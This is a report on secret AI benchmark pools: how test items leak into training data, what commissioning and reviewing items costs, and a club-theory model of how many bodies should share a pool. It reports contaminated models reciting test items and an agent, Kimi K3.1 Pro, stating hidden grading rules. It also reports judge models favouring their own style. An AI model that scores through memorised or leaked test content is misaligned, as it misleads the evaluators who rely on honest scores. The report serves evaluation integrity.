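# Sharing Secret AI Test Items: Cost, Access and the Risk of Leaks

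## What a secret test pool is and who keeps one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring method, that testers use to measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Many benchmarks are public, so anyone can download the questions and check the results. But companies train their models on text from much of the internet, which can include public test questions and their answers. Government institutes, an industry consortium, companies and nonprofits therefore keep some test questions secret.

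### One prompt, from writing to training data

Suppose a testing body hires someone to write a prompt in which a user indirectly asks a chatbot for help with a crime. The prompt and the rule for judging the reply together make up an *item*. The body stores the item with several thousand others in a *secret pool*, which neither the public nor the companies that train models can read, and draws its tests from that pool. It sets aside some of the new items as a *reserve set* and doesn't run them on any model. The reserve set supplies replacements later and also helps detect leaks. If a model does well on the used items but clearly worse on unused ones of the same kind, the used ones have probably leaked.

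The body seldom gets a copy of the model it is testing, so it sends the prompt over the internet to the *developer*, the company that trained the model and runs it on its own machines. This is an *exposure*, a single occasion when an item is shown to a person, an organisation or a model outside the control of the body that keeps it. An exposure may do no harm, but here the developer's system logs the prompt, so the company now has a copy that its staff can read and reuse. That is a *leak*, whether or not anyone at the company has noticed. Some months later an engineer gathers old logs, including the prompt, into training data for the next model. The presence of test items in training data is *contamination*. The next model answers this prompt flawlessly and earns a better safety grade, though it may respond to every other prompt just as the old model did.

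School examiners have a milder form of the problem. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare AI tests with the SAT, the US college admission test, whose owner supervises candidates and keeps questions confidential while they are in use. Candidates remember little of what they read and rarely spread it far. But testing a model through its developer's interface means sending the full text of each question, so every run gives the developer another chance to store it.

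Safety prompts pose a further difficulty because thousands of prompts written to provoke harmful replies would set off the developers' abuse detection, as Isaac Holeman points out in MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026). MLCommons, the consortium behind a large safety benchmark, therefore makes agreements with developers to let its prompts through, but such an agreement can also show the developer which traffic is the test.

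### What happens to items that are not secret

In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues published direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that public test items had entered training data. "Benchleaking" is their word for contamination. They examined four base models, which have gone through the main round of training on text but not the later rounds that produce an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a public benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Because a base model continues whatever text it receives, it will naturally write another question in the same format. The researchers checked whether the model had made up that question or reproduced another item from the same test that wasn't in the input.

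The researchers counted a match only if the model reproduced the complete question, all the answer options and the correct answer, or, for programming problems, the complete reference solution. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but did not count paraphrases. They ran the procedure on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the share of items that each model reproduced on four of them: HumanEval (programming), OpenBookQA (elementary science), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and GPQA-Main (graduate-level science). The last two columns give each model's average score over the whole suite, before and after the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong.

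| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA-Main | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

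The Baidu model drops from first place to last. Coincidence can't explain why it often wrote the items out in the order of the test file, or why it kept the original author's misspelling, "examble", in one programming problem. The adjusted score is best read as a floor, since a model might have solved some of the reproduced items without having memorized them. A result of 0% means that this procedure found nothing, which doesn't prove that the model never saw the items. On one benchmark, WinoGrande, all four models "reproduced" between 12% and 15% of the items, but Qin and colleagues do not count those matches as evidence. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model that sees one can write the other.

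They also found signs of the same thing in a finished agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets computer tasks and grades them with tests that the agent does not see while it works. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a grading rule that did not appear in its instructions or in anything it had read during the task. Its predecessor did so on one. When the researchers prompted the newer model to list its instructions for a musical harmony task, it gave the four vocal ranges that the grading tests check, none of which the task mentions. These counts are rougher than the figures for the base models because an automatic judge made them from one attempt per task. Although the grading rules were hidden during the task, the benchmark's dataset is on a site that hosts such tests.

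The cleanest way to measure how much contamination raises a score is to contaminate a model on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as clean ones. At around a hundred copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum. The models had memorised solutions without learning mathematics they could use elsewhere. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the whole advantage disappeared, and models that had seen the test 316 times got almost nothing right.

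The memorised answers were also fragile when models chose each next word more randomly, which testers can control with a setting. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised that setting from zero to one, scores roughly halved for lightly contaminated models and fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. The drop was largest for long solutions, because a model reciting from memory has to reproduce every word correctly.

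A prompt that a developer logs once may go into training as a single copy, so the results at the low end of the range matter most for a secret pool. One copy of the test barely moved the models' scores, but it greatly raised the probability they assigned to the correct solutions. Almost all the models did better on that measure than the researchers estimate clean training could ever achieve, however much computing power it used. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, while further training on fresh text diluted the effect. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is tiny compared with a leading commercial system. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how many copies of an item would spoil a test of a frontier model.

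Neither study observed a leak from a secret pool. Qin and colleagues worked with published benchmarks, and Schaeffer and colleagues put the items into the training data themselves. The two papers show what happens to items once they are in the data, which is the reason to keep them out.

A comparison by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, comes closer to showing the benefit of secrecy. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, which was fixed in advance and included two non-public benchmarks, it performed like one released eight months earlier. It scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, against 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps secret, it scored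 44% against 60%. PortBench tests a different skill, translating command-line tools from one programming language to another, and DeepSeek's model may simply be weaker at it, so the gap doesn't measure contamination. But with only public items, CAISI would have had much less reason to doubt DeepSeek's figures.

### The bodies that test

MLCommons is a US-based nonprofit consortium that produces common benchmarks for the AI industry. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, covers twelve kinds of hazard. For each language, MLCommons holds 12,000 secret prompts and a practice set of the same size. It also has reserve sets. MLCommons is legally a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business leagues. Its working groups include people from industry, universities, government and civil society, so companies with an interest in the grades can have a voice in the body that awards them.

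The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is a British government body that answers to ministers. It tests models before and after release for dangerous abilities in areas including chemistry, biology and hacking. In an early update, copied on the Longterm Wiki, the institute mentioned more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, all written by experts. As it explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it also keeps the tasks it uses to tune its methods separate from those in the actual test, because a tester who tunes on the test itself will overestimate the model's abilities.

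CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it became CAISSI, and its official NIST page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The wording matches a late September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

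Besides PortBench, CAISI has private benchmarks that it built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but its line of accountability has become less clear, as two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office. Garance Burke also reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. A partner that shares items with CAISI may therefore never see a public result from them.

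The institutes meet through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They confirmed the new name in San Diego in early December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The Network answers to its member governments. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* mentions no shared pool of test items in its account of the meeting, and it lists what evaluators should and should not share as an open question.

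The independent evaluators include both companies and nonprofits. Scale AI, a company accountable to its owners, supplies data to AI developers and ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards using undisclosed datasets. Truong and colleagues rate its protection against contamination as high but trust in it as only moderate. They warn more generally that a firm that both writes tests and sells access or advice could shape the tests to suit paying clients. METR, a nonprofit, tests how well AI agents handle long tasks on their own.

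Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that does not aim to be an auditor itself, apart from some pilot projects, and he mentions no pool of test items. AVERI gets its money from foundations, individuals, an insurance business and some current and former employees of AI companies, and no donor provides more than half. AVERI's Sean McGregor has produced BenchRisk, a method for rating benchmarks. Under this method, the median longevity score among 26 benchmarks is 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scores 75. MLCommons quotes that score but also concedes that AILuminate will become less useful over time.

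### Letting others use the items

Several of these bodies want to know the same things about the same models. Two institutes that both need questions on dangerous chemistry can each pay specialists to write a set, or they can pay for one set and share it. The saving is attractive to an office with CAISI's budget, and using the same items also lets the institutes compare their results directly. A *shared pool* is a secret pool that two or more testing bodies pay for, contribute to or use. A *member* is a body with the right to use the pool, whether or not it may read the items. The *custodian* is the body that stores the items and decides on each request.

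Some secret test items are already shared between organisations. The second non-public benchmark in CAISI's test of DeepSeek was ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles that belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. The set is "semi-private", which CAISI says means that a limited number of third parties may have been exposed to the tasks. CAISI still counts it as uncontaminated. That is reasonable if none of those exposures led to a leak, but outsiders have to take this on trust. Technical safeguards may reduce the need for trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial that Google ran in August 2026 with AVERI, MLCommons and others, in which sealed hardware kept the test prompts from Google.

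The owner of a pool takes a risk when it lets others in, because it can't call an item back once someone has copied it. One careless member, or one logged test run, can spoil an item for all the others, who may go on using it for months before anybody notices. If five bodies have held the item, it may be impossible to find out which of them leaked it. Leaked questions about chemistry or biology might also help someone who wants to do harm. Before opening its pool, a body has to weigh what it would save on writing new items against what it would lose if the old ones leaked.

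## Commissioning the items and counting what they cost

The possible savings from a shared pool depend on how much its items cost and how many a test needs. The number comes first because a testing body must pay to write, check and guard every item it orders.

### How many items to order

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 10% of prompts of some kind, and a tester wants to measure that rate to within 2 percentage points. The tester can only try a sample, which may by chance contain too many prompts that trip the model up, or too few. The standard formula for the size of the sample is

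n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the failure rate and d is the margin of error. The number 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%, so about 95 samples in 100 will give a result within the margin. With p at 0.10 and d at 0.02, n comes to about 864 items. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number, to about 3,457. The tester also has to guess the failure rate in advance. One with no idea should plan for 50%, the worst case, which takes 2,401 items for the same 2-point margin.

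Measuring rare failures takes far more items than measuring common ones. MLCommons gives a model AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, only if no more than 0.1% of its replies break the benchmark's rules (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). A model exactly at that limit would fail about 12 of the 12,000 official prompts, but on a fresh set of the same size, luck alone could put the count anywhere from 6 to 19. Measuring a 0.1% rate to within a fifth of its value, the same relative precision as 10% give or take 2 points, would take about 96,000 items.

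MLCommons also grades each of the twelve hazards separately, using 1,000 prompts for each. A model at the 0.1% threshold for the top grade would fail one prompt on average. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would still fail at most one prompt about 41% of the time, and so earn the top grade for that hazard. When AILuminate came out, the models it tested were not yet safe enough for this to matter much. But as models get safer, it becomes harder to tell them apart with a pool of fixed size.

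A tester that only wants to show that the failure rate is below some limit needs fewer items. If about 3,000 prompts produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

All these figures assume that the items are independent, but a supplier can easily turn one idea into ten prompts by changing a few words. MLCommons let its suppliers write variants of a new "seed" prompt, as long as the variants were not essentially the same prompt, and required suppliers who did this to hand over their templates with an explanation. If 12,000 prompts came in families of ten, and results within a family had a correlation of 0.5 (the family size and correlation are assumed), they would carry about as much information as 2,200 independent prompts. A buyer should therefore count seeds as well as prompts.

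Adding items doesn't reduce every kind of error, either. AILuminate uses a group of language models to judge the replies, and Ghosh and colleagues think mistakes by these judges add more uncertainty than the choice of prompts. If the judges wrongly failed 0.5% of harmless replies (again an assumed figure), they would add 60 false failures to the 12 real ones, and the money would be better spent on improving the judges than on adding items.

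Tests of expert knowledge are usually much smaller, because few people can write the questions. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a confidential mathematics test that the South Korean government funded to help it choose between teams building national AI models. The best model scored 30.4% on the test's hardest set and the runner-up 26.4%, but that set has only 340 problems, so the margin of error on each of these scores is up to 5 points. Because both models faced the same problems, the comparison is somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests, but still not reliable enough to rank them.

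### Choosing the writers

AILuminate has the best-documented procurement of any secret pool. MLCommons published a global call for expressions of interest and also used its direct contacts, which together produced more than 25 candidates. It invited six organisations to submit a full proposal and attend an interview. Six MLCommons members then scored the proposals on five criteria:

- organisational strength and communication
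- strength of the proposal
- previous work and expertise
- method
- cost and budget.

They combined the scores in a weighted average. Another member, who gave no scores, managed the process. After a second round of interviews, MLCommons chose three core suppliers. It also invited several other organisations to run pilot projects for later versions.

The three suppliers delivered roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly over the hazards and over two types of imagined user. The "naive" user asks for harmful help outright, and the "knowledgeable" one adds a simple excuse, such as being a safety researcher. MLCommons then randomly drew a secret official set and a practice set from this pool, each with 12,000 prompts. Developers can get the whole practice set on request, and a tenth of it is public. So for every official prompt, MLCommons bought another that it meant to share with the developers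 being tested. Using three suppliers also improves security, because if one leaked everything it wrote, only about a third of the pool would be exposed.

Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* describes how the data company supplied test prompts to MLCommons. Toloka had six weeks and sent a delivery for review each week. Experts first wrote 200 prompts, which Toloka gave to language models as examples for generating more in bulk. Trained experts then accepted, improved or rejected the results. Toloka produced 12,000 English prompts covering 375 subcategories of risk and translated them into French.

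Generating prompts with a language model is much quicker than writing 12,000 by hand, but it creates another way for them to leak. If the model runs on a developer's machines, that developer has a copy of each prompt before the testing body does. Toloka doesn't name the models it used. MLCommons required its suppliers to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt, so it can at least find those prompts.

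For harder questions, a testing body can approach experts individually. Soohak's organisers emailed mathematics departments and researchers, and recruited 72 of their 86 directly managed contributors this way. The other 14 came through the project's website. The work, including the first round of testing, ran from August to December 2025. To fill the hardest set, the organisers also bought 112 problems in bulk from another project, ScienceBench. ScienceBench contributors could read and comment on one another's problems, but could not see the solutions. This improved some of the problems, but it also meant that these 112, about a third of Soohak's hardest set, had more readers than the rest before the organisers bought them.

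An open contest reaches more people still. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test with 2,500 public questions and a private set, attracted nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries by offering prizes and co-authorship. Contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had failed. That is sensible for a public test, but if those models run on their developers' machines, the screening exposes every question to them before anyone has accepted it. Soohak's organisers screened their questions with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A tester that runs such a model on its own computers can check how hard an item is without showing it to a developer.

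### Terms of the contract

An organisation that wants to share its items later must own them. MLCommons' terms give it ownership of every prompt and the accompanying data, and the right to publish prompts under an open licence. Soohak's directly managed contributors signed a confidentiality agreement and transferred all rights in each problem, its solution and its source files. They could not reuse or republish accepted material. The organisers also told them to avoid pasting draft questions into public chatbots, which is probably the easiest way for a well-meaning writer to leak a question.

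The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI may test any company's model on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. A testing body with such a contract could not add the items to a shared pool unless a developer agreed. For a set of 50 problems, Epoch AI arranged for OpenAI to receive the questions but not the solutions. This makes cheating harder, although a company with good mathematicians could work out the answers itself.

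Contracts should also restrict resale. Ghosh and colleagues include a questionnaire on how AILuminate might fail, which records which safeguards MLCommons had adopted. Two of the risks are that a supplier licenses private data that other parties can also obtain (row 005) and that a supplier sells the same prompts to several organisations (row 006). MLCommons recorded a ban on licensing as adopted for both, and the ban in row 006 is explicitly contractual. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, it marked a stricter safeguard as not adopted, which was to have the benchmark's own authors write all the prompts without suppliers or language models.

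A ban on resale is worth having, but a buyer can't easily see what a supplier sends to its other customers. The ban also covers only the prompts. The supplier keeps its trained writers and its knowledge of what the buyer wanted, and can use both to write similar prompts for a developer a month later.

### Suppliers that also work for developers

This worry is realistic because developers are the main customers in the trade. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter about the market in training tasks, each of which consists of an instruction and an automatic grader. Developers use these tasks to train models by trial and error, but the same task can also serve as a test item. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training tasks outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Suppliers may sell a task to several laboratories or to one exclusively,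 and two founders of such companies independently said an exclusive deal costs four to five times the ordinary price.

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) describe what can go wrong when one company both sells training data and runs secret tests. Their main example is Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it ranked their models, and which also has a partnership with CAISI. They point out that Scale AI could be tempted to favour paying clients, that its test questions might resemble the training data it had sold, and that the same people might write the training answers and later judge the test answers. They do not allege that any of this affected Scale AI's rankings.

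Bansal and Maini did try to measure the last effect, using two language models in place of the staff of two data companies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had nearly equal ratings at the time, each answered 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a smaller model, Mistral, on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had done better. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose that copy only 39.1% of the time. The choice of judge moved each copy by 44 points on the rating scale that chatbot leaderboards use, enough to change its place in a close ranking.

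The experiment is small, and language models may favour their own style more than human experts do. GPT-4o was also close to neutral, so most of the bias came from Claude. The experiment shows a bias in judging, not a leak, and that bias would matter less for questions with a single correct answer. For safety prompts, where someone has to decide whether a reply is acceptable, it is a good reason not to hire the same company to write the items and judge the replies.

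Bansal and Maini recommend that test suppliers disclose their financial ties, and that different organisations handle training and evaluation. They point to finance, where firms have to put barriers between divisions with conflicting interests. A testing body's call for bids could require bidders to list their developer clients and to keep their item writers off developers' projects in the same subject. MLCommons scored its bidders on five criteria, none of which was independence from developers. One of the five, previous work, may even favour companies with developers as clients, since most of the experience comes from working for developers. But a buyer that refuses every such company will have few bidders left, and may do better to recruit its own experts, as Soohak did.

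### Checking the items and keeping some back

Mistakes can survive for a long time in a secret test because outsiders never see the items and so can't report errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that a major revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. Until then, a model could lose marks for a correct answer. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

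Soohak's reviewers compared each writer's answer with the answers of several language models. When the answers differed, the writer had to look again, and drafts whose writers never replied were dropped. The reviewers corrected 87 submissions this way and banned several contributors for trying to submit questions written by a language model. An outside organisation examined a random sample of the problems, because having a second mathematician solve every one would have been prohibitively difficult for most of the hardest. It flagged about 5% of the sample, including some items that were ambiguous and some that it had misunderstood.

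Every additional reviewer is another person who has seen the item. Soohak's organisers let only two reviewers read a submission before its writer had agreed to its inclusion, and deleted withdrawn drafts at once. This protects the items well but limits how many mistakes reviewers can catch. Organisers of a secret pool can partly make up for this by paying their few reviewers to spend more time checking.

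Safety prompts need a different check, because most have no correct answer to verify. MLCommons analysed its prompts for variety, realism and coverage of the hazards. Fifteen volunteers each judged the realism of between 30 and 50 prompts in four languages, which comes to at most 750 prompts, while the English sets alone contain 24,000. A sample of that size would show if a supplier's work was generally poor, but most prompts went into the test without a volunteer judging their realism.

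Many drafts never become items. The organisers of *Humanity's Last Exam* logged more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models could not answer. About 13,000 questions succeeded and went to human reviewers, who cut them to the 2,500 public questions and the private set. A buyer that pays only for accepted items, as Soohak did, leaves writers unpaid for failed drafts but still has to pay someone to read them.

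The last step before testing is to set aside the reserve, as MLCommons did for AILuminate. The custodian should pick it at random from the finished batch, because comparing used and unused items works only if the reserve is as hard as the rest. Ordering the reserve a year later from new writers would make the comparison unreliable, so the buyer has to pay for it at the start, even though the items may go unused for years.

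### What one item costs

Neither MLCommons nor Toloka gives a price for the AILuminate prompts. UK AISI's chemistry and biology questions and CAISI's private benchmarks also seem to have no public prices. A budget for a secret pool therefore has to be based on rates published by other projects.

The cheapest items are ones that already exist. Contributors to *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test in many languages, earn less than a dollar for each question they collect from an existing exam. New questions on AI research papers cost somewhat more in *ELAIPBench* (2025). Writers received a small base payment plus bonuses, and all the collection and checking cost about 50,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000. The only figure for FrontierMath is second-hand. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, reported the rates in what looked like Epoch AI's job advertisements for the project and guessed that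 the total cost was between $400,000 and $2 million.

School and medical examiners have counted these costs for longer. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) examines the budget of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American schoolchildren. For medical exams, *Automated Item Generation* cites a cost range estimated by the testing researcher Rudner. *Ten tips to harnessing generative AI for high-quality MCQS in medical education* repeats that range and adds that one good question may take around 24 hours of work. These two papers probably rely on the same original estimate, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

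| Items | Price per item | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| *INCLUDE-2.0*: existing exam questions | $0.50–$0.70 | Collection, before small bonuses |
| *ELAIPBench*: questions on AI papers | 30 yuan (about $4) | Writer's base pay |
| *Humanity's Last Exam*: academic questions | $5,000 for the best 50, $500 for the next 500 | Prizes only |
| Soohak: mathematics problems | $36–$3,623 | Writer's pay for an accepted problem |
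| FrontierMath, as reported by flying buttress | $300–$1,000 | Writer's pay, without the monthly rate for full-time writers |
| Training tasks, from Barber and Denain | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Supplier's price to a developer |
| Medical exam questions, from *Automated Item Generation* | $1,500–$2,500 | Development |
| US school assessment, from National Academies | $1,000–$20,000, average about $3,700 | Writing and review |

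Writers' pay is only part of the cost. Soohak's organisers set aside $260,000 of their roughly $550,000 in government funding to pay contributors. The full funding works out to about $480 for each of the 1,141 questions, though the cost per question varied widely. Five students together sent in 434 questions, mostly easier ones. Five other contributors, mostly professors writing for the hardest set, earned $68,000 in total.

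The American school assessment is expensive even for its industry, where most items cost from a few hundred dollars to just under $3,000. It also pays an average of $36,500 per item for trials on pupils. AI testers can avoid most of the trial cost, because trying an item on an open-weight model takes minutes. But secrecy raises the price. If Barber and Denain's price range is for tasks that suppliers can sell to several customers (they don't specify), an exclusive task would cost between $800 and $10,000.

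Better models also make hard items more expensive to write. One Soohak contributor recalled that, for an earlier project in 2025, writers could get a problem that models failed from a single specialised paper. As models got better at finding such papers, writers had to combine ideas from several, and one problem for the hardest set often took a day or more. Software that fills in templates can reduce the cost of simpler questions. The National Academies cite research finding that this saves money once a narrow subject needs more than about 173 to 247 items. But questions from the same template resemble each other, so leaking a few could compromise the rest.

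Review prices vary just as widely. *KoBLEX* (2025), a test of Korean law, paid each legal expert about $75 to revise 20 items and evaluate 60. The work was meant to take two and a half hours, or less than two minutes an item, which is too little time to check a research-level mathematics problem.

### A yearly budget

A simple budget is the number of items in the pool times the share replaced each year times the price per item, plus the cost of review, storage, security and staff. The table applies this to two imaginary pools. One holds expert-written questions, with enough in use to measure a 10% failure rate to within 2 percentage points. The other has as many safety prompts in use as AILuminate's official English set. The replacement rate of a quarter comes from the American school assessment, which replaces about 50 of some 200 items each time it runs a test. AI tests may need a different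 rate, depending on how fast their items leak or become too easy.

| | Expert questions | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Items in use | 960 (assumed) | 12,000 (as in AILuminate) |
| Reserve | 240 (assumed) | 3,000 (assumed) |
| Share replaced each year | 25% (assumed) | 25% (assumed) |
| New items each year | 300 | 3,750 |
| Price of an accepted item | $1,000 (assumed) | $20 (assumed) |
| **Writing** | $300,000 | $75,000 |
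| Drafts reviewed per accepted item | 2 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) |
| Review cost per draft | $200 (assumed) | $5 (assumed) |
| **Review** | $120,000 | $37,500 |
| **Storage** | $10,000 (assumed) | $10,000 (assumed) |
| **Security** | $60,000 (assumed) | $60,000 (assumed) |
| **Staff**, two people | $300,000 (assumed) | $300,000 (assumed) |
| **Total for the year** | **$790,000** | **$482,500** |

The totals leave out the cost of running the tests. The first year costs more because the body has to buy the whole pool. On the same assumptions, that year comes to $2.05 million for the expert questions and $820,000 for the safety prompts. If a leak spoiled every item, the body would have to pay that amount again.

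A testing body that budgets only for item writers is likely to run short of money. For the safety prompts, more than three quarters of the yearly cost goes on storage, security and staff, costs that would hardly change if the prompts were free. Similarly, the American school assessment's contract for developing items costs $16.3 million a year, but writing the items and the contract's share of the trials account for only about $4.4 million. The National Academies panel could not understand how the other listed activities made up the rest.

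The yearly cost of the expert questions depends mostly on the price per item. If exclusive rights raised that price from $1,000 to $4,000, the total would more than double, from $790,000 to $1.69 million. At the school assessment's average of $3,700 per item, with rejected drafts also paid for, writing and review alone would cost $2.22 million a year. Even at $790,000, a single pool in one subject would take about 8% of CAISI's $10 million annual budget.

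## Deciding how widely to share: savings against the risk of a leak

A pool of expert questions might cost $790,000 a year. If several organizations split that cost, each new member reduces what the others pay but makes a leak more likely. A simple model can show this tradeoff.

### What each member pays

Suppose that each member has the same chance, p, of leaking the items in a given year, and that one leak spoils the whole pool. A member keeps the items safe with probability 1 − p. If the members leak independently of one another, all n of them keep the items safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

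L = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each member's expected cost for the year is

(M + R × L) ÷ n + a + D × L

Here M is the yearly upkeep of the pool and R is the cost of replacing it after a leak. The members split both equally. Each member also spends an amount a on its own security. D is what a member loses by relying on inflated scores after a leak, for instance by clearing a dangerous model for release. Each member bears the full loss D, because the inflated scores mislead every member.

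This example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars: M = 1, R = 2, a = 0.05 and D = 1. M and R are close to the earlier budget for expert questions, but D is a pure guess.

| Members | Chance of a leak (p = 3%) | Cost per member | Chance of a leak (p = 0.5%) | Cost per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.14 | 0.5% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.53 | 1.5% | 0.41 |
| 6 | 16.7% | **0.44** | 3.0% | 0.26 |
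| 10 | 26.3% | 0.47 | 4.9% | 0.21 |
| 15 | 36.7% | 0.53 | 7.2% | **0.20** |
| 30 | 59.9% | 0.72 | 14.0% | 0.23 |

When p is 3%, a group of six costs each member the least, about $440,000. When p is 0.5%, the best size is fifteen, at about $200,000 each. The exact size matters little. At a p of 0.5%, any size from 12 to 18 keeps each member's cost within $3,000 of the minimum.

For small values of p, L is roughly n × p, and the cheapest size is roughly

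n ≈ √(M ÷ (D × p))

This gives 5.8 members for p = 3% and 14.1 for p = 0.5%, close to the exact answers. R does not appear in the formula because a bigger pool must replace its items more often but has more members to pay for them, and the two effects nearly cancel. The best size depends on the upkeep, the harm from false scores and the members' security. Because of the square root, p must fall to a quarter of its value for the best size to double.

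Better security can save much more money than shrinking the pool. In a pool of ten with p at 3%, expelling four members would save each of the others about $26,000 a year, while keeping all ten and cutting p to 0.5% would save each member about $256,000. Each could spend nearly that much more on security every year and still save money. One way to cut the risk is to run tests inside a secure enclave, sealed hardware that hides the items from the developer, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes.

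### The theory of clubs

Economists have studied this kind of choice since Buchanan asked how many people should share a good that is neither purely private nor open to everyone (*An Economic Theory of Clubs*, 1965). His example is a swimming pool that is too expensive for one person. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. In the simplest version, where all members are alike, the club should stop growing when the saving from one more member no longer makes up for the added crowding.

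In a shared pool of test items, the risk of a leak limits membership as crowding does in other clubs. With p at 3%, a seventh member would cut each member's share of the joint costs by about $24,600 and raise its expected loss from false scores by about $25,000. The club should therefore stop at six members, though the two amounts are nearly equal.

The comparison with a swimming club fails in several ways. Swimmers can see that a pool is crowded, and the crowding eases when some of them go home, whereas a leak can stay hidden and nobody can undo it. A club can also build a bigger pool, and Buchanan works out the best size of the facility and the best number of members together, as the educational series Essential Scholars (2023) explains. But writing more test items doesn't make a leak less likely if every member can still reach all of them.

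People outside the club that shares the test items also rely on the safety scores. If a leak makes a dangerous model look safe, the public bears part of the harm but has no say over who joins. A club that counts only its members' losses will therefore tend to admit too many members.

Buchanan limits the theory to people who join a club for economic reasons rather than for company. Governments often join international bodies for diplomatic reasons, and may admit a partner that makes the pool more expensive for everyone.

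### How far to trust the model

No one has published a measurement of p for secret test items, and the nearest substitutes are poor. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used almost the same formula to estimate how long a conspiracy could stay secret. He assumed that three real scandals, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time they did. He then used the number of people involved and the years that passed to estimate that each person's chance of leaking in a given year is between about 4 and 250 in a million.

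If 20 people at a member body can read the items, Grimes's higher estimate gives that body a p of about 0.5%, the lower of the two values in the example. Grimes deliberately overcounted the people involved, which biases his estimates downward, but he used only secrets that came out, which biases them upward. An estimate based on the number of people also leaves out leaks through a developer's interface.

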